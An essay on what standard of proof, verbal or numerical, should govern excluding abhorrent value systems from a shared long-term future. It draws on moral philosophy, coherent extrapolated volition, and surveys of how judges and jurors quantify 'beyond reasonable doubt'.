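# Words or numbers as the standard for excluding abhorrent value systems from the long-term future

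## What it means to exclude a value system, and what a standard of proof adds

Moral philosophers who work on the long-term future study what may happen over the coming thousands or millions of years and what people alive now can do to make it go better. People disagree about what "better" means and may well go on disagreeing, so some writers expect groups with rival values to divide up the future's resources, which could eventually include whole galaxies. Someone would then have to decide whether every group gets a share, including groups whose values nearly everyone else finds monstrous.

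Here, a value system is a set of basic views about what is good or right that a person or group would use to shape the future. To exclude a value system is to deny it any share of the future's resources and any say over them. Judges who decide on exclusion can make a wrongful exclusion, shutting out a value system that did not deserve it, or a wrongful inclusion, giving a share to one that they should have shut out. They will never be completely certain, so a rule for exclusion needs a standard of proof, which sets how certain they must be. The standard can be in words, such as "beyond reasonable doubt", or a number, such as 95%.

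### Why rival values might share the future

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in detail that we should expect some kind of division. They start from their earlier claim that only a narrow range of possible futures captures most of the value humanity could achieve. If so, a very good future probably needs people who aim at it. We might reach one if nearly everyone comes to hold the correct moral view and acts on it, or if only some people do but they get most of what they want by bargaining with the rest.

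MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that nearly everyone will agree. People today agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any goal, so the agreement is little evidence of what people ultimately want. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. They think moral reflection may work the same way, and that people have done very little of it so far.

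They put more hope in trade. Suppose most people have fairly ordinary ideas of a good society, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its utopia, and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would then get close to the best future it can imagine, and the bargain might be possible even if one group were far smaller than the other. Groups could also trade because they care about different places or because some are less patient than others. Sometimes the same resources could serve both groups. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create a society of beings who have both. There is less room for trade when two groups each want as many resources as possible and have very specific ideas about how to use them, so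 worshippers of two different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a world after the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly what a human mind can do), where decision-makers are millions or even billions of times richer than people are now. They assume that superintelligent advisers would help each group reflect and find bargains, and that superintelligence could make contracts iron-clad, so the parties would not have to trust one another. The logic of the Milky Way bargain requires only that groups want different things and that there is some way of holding them to the deal.

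The negotiations become more awkward if they include the torment creed, a hypothetical value system whose adherents want some beings to suffer as an end in itself. Its adherents are few and willing to trade, and they ask for a modest share of distant galaxies in which to create those beings. On the face of it, this is the same sort of request that the utilitarians made.

How bad it would be to grant the request depends on how heavily suffering weighs against happiness. In a note to the collected edition of MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse do a relevant calculation about threats, where one group promises to do something terrible unless another meets its demands. They suppose that 1% of all resources goes into carrying out the worst possible threats. If bad things weigh the same as good things, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, because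 99 parts of good less 1 part of bad leaves 98. If bad things weigh 100 times as much, the 1% outweighs everything else and the future is worse than nothing. The same arithmetic applies to a creed that would use its 1% to produce suffering unprovoked. MacAskill tentatively estimates that bad things deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of good things, which would put the loss at 5 to 11 points, a large loss from accommodating a small minority but well short of ruin.

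MacAskill and Moorhouse offer no test for excluding a value system, and they also worry about excluding too much. They warn that under majority rule, the majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly. Their example is most rich countries' treatment of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which they consider arguably not very harmful to society. MacAskill also wants the world to reach a state in which many different moral views can flourish. Anyone who wants that, and also wants to keep the torment creed away from the galaxies, needs a rule that distinguishes the creed from views that are only unpopular.

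### Harsanyi on antisocial preferences

The economist John Harsanyi faced a smaller version of this problem. His essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", which Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, defends preference utilitarianism, the view that morality should aim at satisfying people's preferences overall. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants are the final test of what is good for that person. He made one correction, replacing the preferences people show in their behaviour with their "true" ones, those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were calm enough to choose well.

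That correction does not exclude cruel preferences, since a cruel person can be well informed, careful and calm. So Harsanyi also removed "all clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the calculation, even where they are a person's true preferences. He argued that utilitarian duties to other people rest on general goodwill and human sympathy, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of sheer sadism. On Harsanyi's account, the sadist remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality", so his preferences that are not antisocial, such as wanting a decent dinner, still count.

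This is milder than exclusion as defined above, because it disregards a preference and leaves the person's other wants in place. The difference may be slight for the torment creed, because if its adherents have built their whole plan for the future around making beings suffer, little of the plan would remain without the cruelty. They would still be entitled to food, company and everything else they want as ordinary people.

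Harsanyi acknowledged that his view was open to dispute and cited the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart for the contrary position. He also discussed the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who held that people need respect only one another's "legitimate" interests. He objected that Nelson gave no clear formal criterion for telling legitimate interests from illegitimate ones. Harsanyi thought a satisfactory theory of the distinction would be a major step forward, but he left it for another occasion. His own list has a similar weakness. Sadism is an easy case, but most people feel envy and resentment, and resentment may be a response to unfair treatment.

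Harsanyi's only guidance on how sure one must be before discounting a preference is the word "clearly", which is ambiguous. A preference might be clearly antisocial because it is an extreme case, or because there is very good evidence that somebody has it. He admitted in his conclusion that people often lack reliable information about one another's preferences, especially their "true" preferences, but he did not ask how much doubt should stop a society from discounting what somebody wants.

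### Whose wishes count in coherent extrapolated volition

A second dispute comes from the theory of how to direct a very powerful AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, proposed an answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which introduced the idea of the same name. According to Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the AI should do what people would want if they knew everything it knew, could think as fast as it does and understood themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

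The article counts the wishes of every living human, including small children and tribes who have never heard of AI. It leaves out animals, the dead and intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe, unless living people would decide on reflection to include them. The reasoning is partly moral, because ignoring powerless living people is nasty, and partly political, because rivals might agree on "everyone alive" without a fight. Neither reason has persuaded everyone. One reader replied on the site that rich people could just as well argue for weight according to present influence, and parents of large families for weight on behalf of future generations. A forum post, *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, compares extrapolating the wishes of all humankind with extrapolating those of a subset, and one option it lists is to extrapolate a single person's.

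The hard case for including everybody is what Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90% of people, after all that reflection, would happily endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt them. Should the minority who built the AI go along with it? The proposed solution runs in stages:

1. Work out what everyone would want.
2. Work out what the contributors to the project would want, and let that result give a plain yes or no to the plan from stage 1.
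3. If the answer is no, work out the plan again without those parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would, given unchecked power, act without any concern for others.
4. Put the new plan to the contributors' vote. If it fails as well, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

Stage 3 is an exclusion rule with a fairly definite criterion. Even the people it targets would find it hard to argue against, because those who think it fine to act without regard for others have little ground for complaint when others do the same to them. The rule would exclude an adherent of the torment creed who would trample on everybody if he had the power. It might not exclude one who is considerate towards most people but wants one class of beings to suffer, depending on who counts as "others". The votes in stages 2 and 4 use a much looser test, whether a plan is too horrible to allow. No stage allows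 for doubt about what a given person would want, because the procedure assumes that the AI can work that out.

In 2023 Yudkowsky raised a further worry, which he credited to Thomas Cederborg, about bargaining in which a randomly chosen participant becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people would sincerely prefer to create Hell for everyone but themselves, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The 1% chance of Hell then counts for minus 1, and the 99% chance of something better counts for at most plus 0.99, so everyone else would accept a worthless future rather than let the talks fail. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should start from the random-dictator rule. Changing the terms of the bargain in this way may sometimes have the same effect as exclusion without anyone having to judge a value system. It would not help against the torment creed if its adherents had honestly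 acquired a share of their own.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is a rule about how sure a decision-maker must be before acting on a finding. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979), described it as expressing the "degree of confidence" that society thinks a factfinder should have in the correctness of factual conclusions. American law has three standards in regular use:

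- **Preponderance of the evidence**, for ordinary civil cases such as a contract dispute. Lawyers usually take it to mean "more likely than not".
- **Clear and convincing evidence**, for some civil cases with graver consequences.
- **Beyond reasonable doubt**, for criminal convictions.

*Addington* shows how courts choose between them. A mother had petitioned to have her son committed indefinitely to a mental hospital, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strong the case for confining him must be. It held that a preponderance of the evidence was too little, and that states could require "unequivocal" proof but did not have to. When the case went back to Texas, the state's supreme court adopted the clear and convincing standard in *State v. Addington*, defining it as proof that produces "a firm belief or conviction" that the allegations are true.

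All three standards are verbal, meaning they are stated only in words. A quantified standard gives a probability instead. For example, it might allow exclusion only if the judges' credence (their degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) that a value system is abhorrent is at least 0.95. Raising either kind of standard makes wrongful exclusion less likely and wrongful inclusion more likely.

### What counts as abhorrent, and how sure one must be

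An exclusion rule has two parts. The abhorrence criterion describes what a value system must be like before judges may exclude it, and the standard of proof sets how sure they must be that it fits that description. A rule can be precise in one part and vague in the other, but people who ask for a "precise" rule often do not say which part they mean.

| | Verbal standard | Quantified standard |
|---|---|---|
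| **Vague criterion** | Exclude a value system if it is abhorrent beyond reasonable doubt. | Exclude a value system if the judges are at least 95% sure that it is abhorrent. |
| **Exact criterion** | Exclude a value system if, beyond reasonable doubt, its adherents would create beings in order to make them suffer. | Exclude a value system if the judges are at least 95% sure that its adherents would create beings in order to make them suffer. |

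Two judges could apply the rule in the top right-hand corner to the torment creed and reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence. One takes "abhorrent" to mean "condemned by nearly every moral tradition", reports a credence of 0.99, and excludes the creed. The other takes it to mean "such that no reasonable person could hold it", has met some thoughtful adherents, reports 0.7, and does not exclude it. The 95% threshold cannot resolve their disagreement because they are assigning probabilities to different claims.

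Under the rule in the bottom left-hand corner, both judges know exactly what to look for, but they can still disagree about how much proof is enough. Suppose the creed's founding texts demand suffering for its own sake, though some adherents insist that the suffering is a penance that benefits the sufferer in the end. Given this slightly mixed evidence, both judges arrive at a credence of 0.9, but only one regards that as beyond reasonable doubt. Real judges also differ when researchers ask them to put a percentage on the phrase. A stated number would settle the disagreement between the two judges.

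An exact criterion can still be the wrong one. Read literally, "wants some beings to suffer for its own sake" describes the torment creed, but it also describes some retributivists about punishment, who believe that it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, even when nobody gains by it. "Would create beings in order to make them suffer" does not cover these retributivists. Choosing between the two wordings is a moral decision, and a higher standard of proof would not protect a retributivist whom the first wording plainly covers.

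None of the three discussions of values above assigns a probability to exclusion. The 1% in *Better Futures* is a share of resources, and the 1% in Yudkowsky's note is a share of the population. The evidence on how people handle verbal and numerical standards comes largely from law, and it applies to value systems only by analogy.

The analogy with a criminal trial fits exact abhorrence criteria better than vague ones. A jury in a murder trial has to say how sure it is that the defendant killed somebody, but not how sure it is that murder is wrong, because the legislature has already decided that. An exact criterion likewise decides the moral question in advance and leaves the judges with a question of fact about what a creed's adherents want. With a vague criterion, the judges must also be confident of a moral claim, and philosophers dispute whether such a claim can have a probability. The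 analogy is also imperfect because a criminal court judges past events, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly picture the bargaining as taking place before anyone has settled space on a large scale. The judges of the torment creed would therefore be predicting what its adherents would do with galaxies that nobody had yet reached.

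## What percentage judges and jurors give for "beyond reasonable doubt"

Since the late 1960s, researchers have asked judges, jurors and members of the public what percentage certainty "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. In the larger surveys, the judges' average is always close to 90%. Individual answers range from about 50% to 100%, and lay people's answers vary more than judges'. There are no equivalent surveys for value systems, because nobody formally judges them yet.

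### Four surveys of judges

The survey that later researchers usually compare theirs with is by Rita Simon of the University of Illinois. According to Seltzer, Canan, Cannon and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards By The Numbers*, she wrote to about 1,200 state and federal judges and a third of them answered. Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, printed the judges' answers beside those of jurors and students. The judges had to say how likely it must be, on a scale from 0 to 10, that a defendant committed the act before they would find him guilty. Of the 347 whose figures appear in the table:

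- 106 chose 10, the top of the scale
- 112 chose 9 or 9.5
- 79 chose 8 or 8.5
- 50 chose 7.5 or less, and one of these chose 5

The mean was 8.9 out of 10, but it doesn't show how much the judges disagreed, which matters for exclusion. If the evidence left all these judges with a credence of exactly 0.9, 197 would have enough to convict and 150 would not.

In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Weinstein, a federal trial judge, had to decide how strong the government's proof must be at a sentencing hearing. He asked judges on his own court, the Eastern District of New York, what percentage they attached to each legal standard, and ten replied. Nine gave figures for "beyond reasonable doubt", which ranged from 76% to 95% and averaged about 86%. Four of the nine said exactly 85%. The tenth put "preponderance of the evidence" at 51% but said he could not estimate the higher standards numerically.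 Weinstein thought that "beyond reasonable doubt" could never mean 100%, because courts would then have to acquit all the guilty.

*Burdens of Proof* (McCauliff, 1982) gives a partial answer to why 106 of the earlier judges chose 10. McCauliff modelled her questionnaire on Weinstein's and sent it in 1981 to every active, senior and retired federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices. She received 195 completed forms, and another 60 judges sent letters giving their views. Her account of the method does not include the number of questionnaires she sent, so the response rate cannot be calculated. For "beyond reasonable doubt", 171 judges gave a percentage, with a mean of 90.28%. None gave less than 50%, and 21 gave 100%.

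One judge explained that proof must be "100% beyond a reasonable doubt", since any reasonable doubt means that the prosecution has failed. He was describing how completely the prosecution must meet the standard, whereas McCauliff wanted to know how probable guilt must be. Another judge held that even a preponderance of the evidence required 100%, which makes sense only if read the same way. A third, who sent no figures, would throw out any evidence that raised only unreasonable doubts and then require 100% of the rest to point to guilt. So some of the answers at the top of the scale are probably not credences. This hardly matters for McCauliff's average, which falls only to about 89% without the 21 judges who answered 100%. It matters more for Simon's, which falls from 8.9 to 8.4 without the tens. Some of those tens may have been meant as 98% or 99%, because the answers in the table go up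 in half points, with nothing between 9.5 and 10.

Seltzer and colleagues, who ran the most recent of the four surveys, avoided the problem of judges not replying by handing out questionnaires at five training conferences between 2007 and 2012, where nearly everybody in the room filled one in. All but three of the 124 judges who responded were from state trial courts. Their mean for "beyond reasonable doubt" was 90.1%, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the mean) of 7.0 points. About 44% of the judges gave a figure above 90%, 42% gave one from 81% to 90%, and 13% gave one from 71% to 80%. One judge gave a figure between 51% and 60%. Answers for this phrase did not differ by how long the judges had served, whether they had been through an election or whether they mostly heard criminal cases. The researchers call this a convenience sample, because it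 consisted of judges who happened to attend a conference.

Simon, McCauliff and Seltzer's team recruited their judges in different ways, up to forty years apart, and all got an average of about 90%. This is good evidence that American judges share a rough idea of what "beyond reasonable doubt" requires. The agreement is weaker when measured by how much doubt each judge would accept. Answers of 80% and 95% were both common, and a judge who convicts at 80% accepts four times as much doubt as one who requires 95%.

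Courts have already misused these numbers, and two descriptions of them don't match the 1971 table. Both McCauliff and Seltzer's team divide Simon's judges into equal thirds, with the top third at 100% and the middle third at 90% or 95%. McCauliff puts the bottom third at more than 80%, and Seltzer's team puts it at 80%. In the 1971 table, the bottom group has 129 judges, which is more than a third, and 50 of them are below 80%.

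In *In re As.H.* (2004), a woman robbed by three young men in Washington, D.C., identified one of them from photographs and put her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten. There was no other evidence, and the trial judge found the boy guilty. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed the finding by two votes to one, relying partly on Simon and Mahan. The majority wrote that very few judges, "if any", would think 80% sufficient, and that all of them would find 70% "altogether inadequate". In Simon and Mahan's table, however, 108 of the 347 judges had named 8 or less out of ten as enough, and 27 had named 7 or less. The dissenting judge called trying to put a number on the standard "a search for fool's gold".

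### Judges who objected to the question

Many judges disliked being asked for a percentage. Most of those who filled in McCauliff's form said little about this, so the complaints come largely from the letters. The most common complaint was that a percentage is misleading because a standard of proof calls for a judgment of quality, not quantity. Others called percentages mechanical, too theoretical or unknown to the law, or said that judges do not think in such terms. One wrote that a percentage was only the "multiplier" and that the judge did not know what the "multiplicand" should be. Presumably he meant that 90% is of little use without knowing what it is 90% of.

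Several judges thought the type of case mattered more than the standard. One said that without a case to decide, any statement about standards was purely "subjective". In their letters, some judges criticized the verbal standards as strongly as the numbers, calling standards of proof "semantics" or "only for lay people". One thought the only meaningful question was whether the factfinders were satisfied.

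Simon also put a more practical proposal to her judges: jurors would estimate the probability that the defendant committed the crime, and the court would work out the verdict from their estimates. More than 90% of the judges preferred to keep the existing system, as did 62% of the jurors and 69% of the students. The judges argued that a percentage cannot take in all the tangible and intangible factors in a case, and that jurors already understand the standards as judges intend them. Simon and Mahan pointed out that their own data were evidence against the second argument. Judges put "preponderance of the evidence" at 6.1 out of 10 on average, while jurors put it at 7.7, almost as high as the jurors' own figure for a criminal conviction.

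The judge who could not name a figure without a case in front of him raised a difficulty that would be worse for value systems. A trial judge can look back on hundreds of cases when a researcher asks where he draws the line. People deciding whether to exclude the torment creed would have few past decisions or none, so any threshold they named beforehand would be a guess about how they would feel. The complaint about how judges think may not carry over, because it describes the habits of one profession, and a body set up to judge value systems could be staffed with people used to working with probabilities.

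The averages cover only judges who were willing to put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt". About two-thirds of the judges Simon wrote to did not answer, and 21 judges told McCauliff that they did not answer questionnaires, or did so only with official sponsorship. These judges might have a stricter idea of the standard, a laxer one, or no settled idea, so the averages may not represent judges as a whole.

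Judges who are willing to give a figure may not act on it. One legal scholar, Underwood, suspected that Simon's judges had stated what they took to be correct doctrine rather than what they would do on the bench. McCauliff replied that Underwood gave no reason for this. She also noted that Simon had asked the judges what probability a jury would have in mind, and what a judge sitting without a jury would, and got nearly the same answers each time. This is weak evidence against Underwood's suspicion, since a judge who was reciting doctrine would presumably give the same answer to each question.

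### Jurors, students and the public

Simon and Mahan partly compared what people say with what they do. They had 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, listen to a recorded homicide trial of about forty minutes and deliberate in groups of six. Afterwards the jurors answered the same question as the judges. Their mean was 7.9 and their median 8.6, because some very low answers pulled the mean down. Twenty-five jurors chose 10, but 11 chose 5 or less, which taken literally means they would convict someone as likely to be innocent as guilty. Some of those 11 may have misread the scale. The 88 sociology students who went through the same procedure in a classroom gave 8.9, the same as the judges.

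Before deliberating, 32 of the jurors had also estimated the probability that the defendant did it and then given a verdict. The dozen or so who said "guilty" had put the probability at 6.8 on average, well short of the 7.9 that the jurors later named as their minimum for conviction. That gap is worrying, but a dozen people are too few to prove much, and they may simply have been the jurors with the lowest thresholds.

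The percentage people give may depend on the defendant they have in mind. Conklin (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt Ratcheting*, gave each of 98 students one of three short case summaries and asked for a verdict, how certain they were, and the minimum certainty that would count as beyond reasonable doubt. Those who read about a man accused of assaulting an elderly woman for a dare gave an average minimum of 61.9%. The others read about a tired student accused of selling one can of beer to a twenty-year-old while working a night shift at a petrol station during exams, and their average was 80.2%. Across all three groups, 14.5% of the students gave 50% or less.

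Conklin concluded that people raise the standard to acquit defendants they like and lower it to convict those they dislike. The seriousness of the charges does not explain the result, because Simon and Mahan's respondents wanted more certainty for worse crimes. Their jurors' median was 9.5 for murder and 7.5 for petty larceny. But Conklin also found that students wanted 86.8% certainty when the clerk in the beer story was Tom and 73.6% when the clerk was Lisa, although only the name and sex had changed. He had no good explanation for this. If that change can produce a 13-point gap in groups this small, chance may account for a good part of the 18-point gap between the clerk and the assailant. His hypothesis is still worth a better test, because adherents of the torment creed would be extremely unsympathetic defendants.

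Eighteen years after his first poll, Weinstein reported a small survey of jurors. In *Vargas v. Keane*, Judge Cabranes (1996) wrote for a federal appeals court that a New York trial judge had defined reasonable doubt lawfully. Weinstein, a visiting judge on the panel, agreed in a separate opinion that included the survey. He had given a questionnaire to 12 jurors and 4 alternates who had just finished a simple credit card fraud trial. They read 14 explanations of the standard and wrote down for each how sure they would need to be, from 51% to 100%.

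The plain statement that the government must prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt averaged 93.6%. Ten of the 14 people who answered that item wrote 100%, and the other four wrote 60%, 75%, 85% and 90%. Most of the longer explanations came out between 79% and 94%. The lowest of these, which federal courts in New York had approved, defines a reasonable doubt as one that would make a reasonable person hesitate in the most important of his or her own affairs. Weinstein thought jurors could misunderstand this definition, since few people would marry or have children if they needed proof beyond reasonable doubt that it was the right decision.

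One wording, which told jurors that they needed "not an absolute or mathematical certainty, but a moral certainty", produced far lower percentages. Weinstein reported an average of 55.3%, although the 14 answers he printed average nearly 60%. They ranged from 10% to 100%, but the scale was supposed to start at 51%. Some jurors evidently took "moral", coming straight after "not an absolute or mathematical certainty", to mean a much weaker requirement. This is a reason to avoid "moral certainty" in a standard for judging moral views, where it might seem a natural choice. Weinstein warned that his sample was too small for any firm conclusion. The same people read all 14 wordings, so they may have exaggerated the differences.

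The figures given by people outside the courts vary at least as much. Seltzer and colleagues describe a survey by Harry Saunders, who trained 130 college-educated business people in probability before asking them for a figure. Their answers ranged from 50% to 99.9%. Seltzer and colleagues also cite Horowitz and Kirkpatrick's experiment on jury instructions, in which 480 jury-eligible adults put the prosecution's burden at only 61%.

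*The criminal standard of proof* (Zander, 2020) reported that the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" has been going out of use in England. Official guidance told judges to drop it because it confused jurors, and to speak of being "sure" instead. The English courts have consistently refused to give a percentage. In an interview published by Oxford University Press (2018), the legal academics Adrian Keane and Paul McKeown cited research in which jurors' figures for being convinced of guilt ranged from 51% to 92%. They said English judges generally don't define "sure" or "beyond reasonable doubt".

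More recent English work suggests that many people take "sure" to set a standard that is almost impossible to meet. *Comprehension of "sure" as the description of the criminal standard of proof* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2025) surveyed 1,152 people eligible for jury service in England and Wales. It concluded that judges should always tell juries what degree of probability can justify a guilty verdict. LSE's *A vague concept* (2026), a short notice about the survey, warned of a serious risk that jurors understand "sure" as "absolutely certain". According to New Law Journal's *How sure is 'sure'?* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey, 76% chose "absolutely certain" as the threshold for guilt, and 51% thought that any doubt at all should lead to an acquittal. Zander's earlier research, which did ask for numbers, found that around half the public wanted 100% before convicting.

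Both countries have a large group who say they want certainty, including the 25 of the 69 American jurors who chose the very top of the scale. The American jurors look less strict than the English public because a group at the bottom of the scale pulled their average down to 7.9 out of 10. A question about words, such as the one where 76% chose "absolutely certain", may give people with such low standards no way to express them.

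For *How large can reasonable doubt be*, a 2019 British poll, YouGov gave people a definition of reasonable doubt and asked them to imagine a trial that hinged on a single piece of evidence. They had to say how likely that evidence must be to be accurate for a guilty verdict. This differs from the probability of guilt, which also depends on everything else the jury knows about the defendant. If a 95% accurate test identifies someone in a city of a million as the culprit, and nothing else links that person to the crime, the person is probably innocent. YouGov's results are therefore not directly comparable with Simon's or McCauliff's.

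### Whether a new phrase would do as well

Judges agree fairly well about "beyond reasonable doubt", but much less about some other legal phrases they often use. Seltzer's team asked the same 124 judges about six standards. "Probable cause" is what police need for an arrest or a search, and "reasonable suspicion" is the lower standard they need to stop and frisk somebody. "Substantial probability" is what some courts require to hold a defendant in jail until trial.

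| Standard | Mean, Seltzer and colleagues | Standard deviation | Mean, McCauliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.1% | 7.0 | 90.3% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4% | 10.6 | 75.0% |
| Substantial probability | 55.3% | 17.6 | not asked |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4% | 5.4 | 55.3% |
| Probable cause | 49.7% | 16.6 | 44.5% |
| Reasonable suspicion | 42.1% | 22.5 | 29.6% |

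Answers for "reasonable suspicion" ranged from 10% or less to more than 90%. The two surveys also differ most on this phrase, by over 12 points, though some of that gap may be because McCauliff asked federal judges and Seltzer's team asked mostly state judges.

Judges agree more closely on the percentage for "beyond reasonable doubt" than on the one for "reasonable suspicion". A new phrase for excluding value systems, such as "manifestly and gravely abhorrent", could produce either level of agreement if judges were left to decide how sure it requires them to be.

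Part of the agreement on "beyond reasonable doubt" arises because the scale stops at 100%. When the average is 90%, nobody can be more than 10 points above it, whereas an average of 42% leaves plenty of room on both sides. This limit can't fully explain the agreement, because "preponderance of the evidence" is in the middle of the scale and has the smallest spread. But lawyers define that phrase as "more likely than not", which is almost a number. "Clear and convincing evidence" is neither as close to the top of the scale nor defined so numerically, and its spread is about twice that of the preponderance standard.

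Regular use is evidently not enough to produce agreement. Judges apply "probable cause" constantly, yet their figures for it vary more than twice as much as those for "beyond reasonable doubt". The U.S. Supreme Court has given them no figure to follow, saying that probable cause is "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages". Seltzer and colleagues noticed that judges apply the three phrases with the widest spread alone, before the trial, while the other three are also used to reach verdicts and are given to juries. They do not show why this should matter. Judges who have to explain a phrase to juries may settle on a common account of it. If so, a small body that applied its own phrase to value systems and never had to explain it to anyone would probably have a spread closer to that of the pretrial phrases.

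A new phrase would also be unfamiliar to the people applying it. When McCauliff sent out her questionnaire, "reasonable suspicion" had been part of American law for thirteen years, yet one federal judge left it blank because he had "never heard of this one". Small changes in wording changed the averages too. The Supreme Court treats "probable cause" and "reasonable cause" as the same thing, but McCauliff's judges put them at 44.5% and 40.7%. They put "more probable than not" nearly 3 points below "preponderance of the evidence", even though the first is the definition of the second.

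So judges' interpretations of an invented phrase would probably vary more like their interpretations of "probable cause" than those of "beyond reasonable doubt". If judges put the new phrase at 75% on average, with the same standard deviation as "probable cause", roughly a third of them would set their threshold below 58% or above 92%. Whether the torment creed got its galaxies could then depend on who was on the panel.

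The drafters could avoid some of this by writing "abhorrent beyond reasonable doubt". Judges with legal training would probably take this to mean about 90%, but people from other professions and countries might not. None of these surveys asked about a moral claim, so nobody knows whether people would give the same figure for one. The drafters could learn a little more from a small survey before choosing the words. Weinstein needed only 16 people and one questionnaire to find that "moral certainty" could mean 10% to one juror and 100% to another.

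## Whether vague wording leads to inconsistent decisions

Critics of "beyond reasonable doubt" often conflate three complaints: that the phrase has no agreed meaning, that different people demand different amounts of certainty under it, and that the same person demands more certainty in one case than in another. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and fixing one problem may not fix the others.

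A panel whose members cannot define "abhorrent beyond reasonable doubt" could still decide consistently, if every member would exclude a creed at a credence of 90% and none would at 89%. On another panel, everyone might agree that the phrase requires great confidence in the verdict, but reach different decisions because half the members take that to mean 80% and half take it to mean 95%. The members of a third panel might all use 90% for every creed except the torment creed, which disgusts them so much that they all drop to 70%. They would agree with one another but require less confidence to exclude that creed than any other.

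### Whether the phrase has a definite meaning

In *Is Reasonable Doubt Reasonable?* (2003), the philosopher Larry Laudan called the notion of reasonable doubt "obscure, incoherent, and muddled". Buisman (2024) quotes these words in *Definite Convictions* to support his own view that nobody knows what the phrase means.

Courts' differing explanations of reasonable doubt are some evidence that vague wording leads to inconsistent decisions. *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, by Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson, cites a count of at least six explanations in the federal appeals courts and many more in the states. Examples include a doubt based on reason, an "actual and substantial" doubt and a doubt that the juror can articulate. A juror who feels strongly uneasy about a witness but cannot say why has a substantial doubt that she cannot articulate, so she should acquit under the second explanation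 and convict under the third.

Laudan also objected that the standard is subjective, since jurors learn that they have proof by being convinced, whereas in most serious inquiries people become convinced by finding proof. The U.S. Supreme Court's language supports his objection. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (DeSimone, Leisten and colleagues, 2025) points out that *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979) required jurors to reach "a subjective state of near certitude". A credulous juror and a suspicious one could both follow that instruction and return opposite verdicts on the same evidence. Likewise, a judge who is easily disgusted would reach near certitude that a creed is abhorrent sooner than a calmer colleague. "Near certitude" is also hard to reconcile with the 90% that judges usually give for the standard, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that the defendant is innocent.

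Buisman traces part of the confusion to the history of the phrase "reasonable doubt". He follows the legal historian James Whitman, who argued that it originally served to reassure jurors who feared for their souls if they condemned someone while in doubt. Buisman's earliest recorded example comes from the trial of British soldiers after the Boston Massacre of 1770. John Adams, defending them, told the jurors never to declare a man guilty if they doubted his guilt. The prosecutor, Robert Paine, answered that only reasonable doubts counted. Most of the state courts that later adopted the phrase had previously allowed acquittal on any doubt, so it made convictions easier there too. A panel that had to condemn a value system might also find the phrase reassuring, whether or not it made the verdict more accurate.

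Laudan's criticism of "beyond a reasonable doubt" is stronger for jurors than for judges. Judges' survey answers suggest that they share a rough idea of what the phrase means, but no official definition contains that idea, and jurors hearing their first case have had no chance to learn it.

### Courts that refuse to define it

Some American courts respond to these difficulties by not explaining "reasonable doubt" to juries. The strictest federal court on this is the Seventh Circuit Court of Appeals. In the trial that led to *United States of America v. Thomas R. Alt* (2023), the prosecutor reminded the jury that his burden was not proof beyond all doubt, or beyond any shadow of a doubt. Alt's lawyer objected that this amounted to defining the standard. The trial judge let the remark stand, but told the jurors that he had given them no definition and that it was "for you to ultimately determine"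 what reasonable doubt was.

Judge St. Eve, writing for the appeals court, held that the trial judge should have sustained the objection. She upheld the conviction anyway, because the evidence was overwhelming and she thought the trial judge's reminder had undone any harm. The reminder was an odd remedy if the aim is consistency, because the prosecutor's remark was more or less correct and the trial judge had invited twelve jurors to settle the standard for themselves.

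Judge Kirsch agreed with the result but wanted to change the rule, which no other federal appeals court shares. He would have had the trial judge read the jury a model instruction after the closing speeches. It describes proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt, and tells them to acquit if they see "a real possibility" that the defendant is not guilty. The rule is older than *Alt*, which Buisman presents as the moment when the Seventh Circuit moved from discouraging definitions to forbidding them. In *United States v. Glass* (1988), the jury asked for a more precise definition, the judge refused, and the Seventh Circuit approved the refusal.

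In *Reasonable Doubt*, Contarino (2021) lists the reasons courts give for refusing to define "reasonable doubt". Some think ordinary words need no explanation. Others say that any definition would use terms that also need defining, or that a careless one might mislead the jury. The Supreme Court said in 1880 that attempts to explain the phrase do not usually make it clearer to jurors, and in *Victor v. Nebraska* (1994) it held that the Constitution neither requires nor forbids a definition.

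DeSimone and colleagues count at least ten American jurisdictions that require courts to define reasonable doubt for jurors, at least five that forbid it, and at least twenty-three that do neither. As lawyers asking the Supreme Court to settle the matter, they had an interest in making the division look deep, but the basic pattern is not in dispute. By their count, Iowa state courts must give a defendant's jury a definition, while courts in neighboring Illinois are forbidden to.

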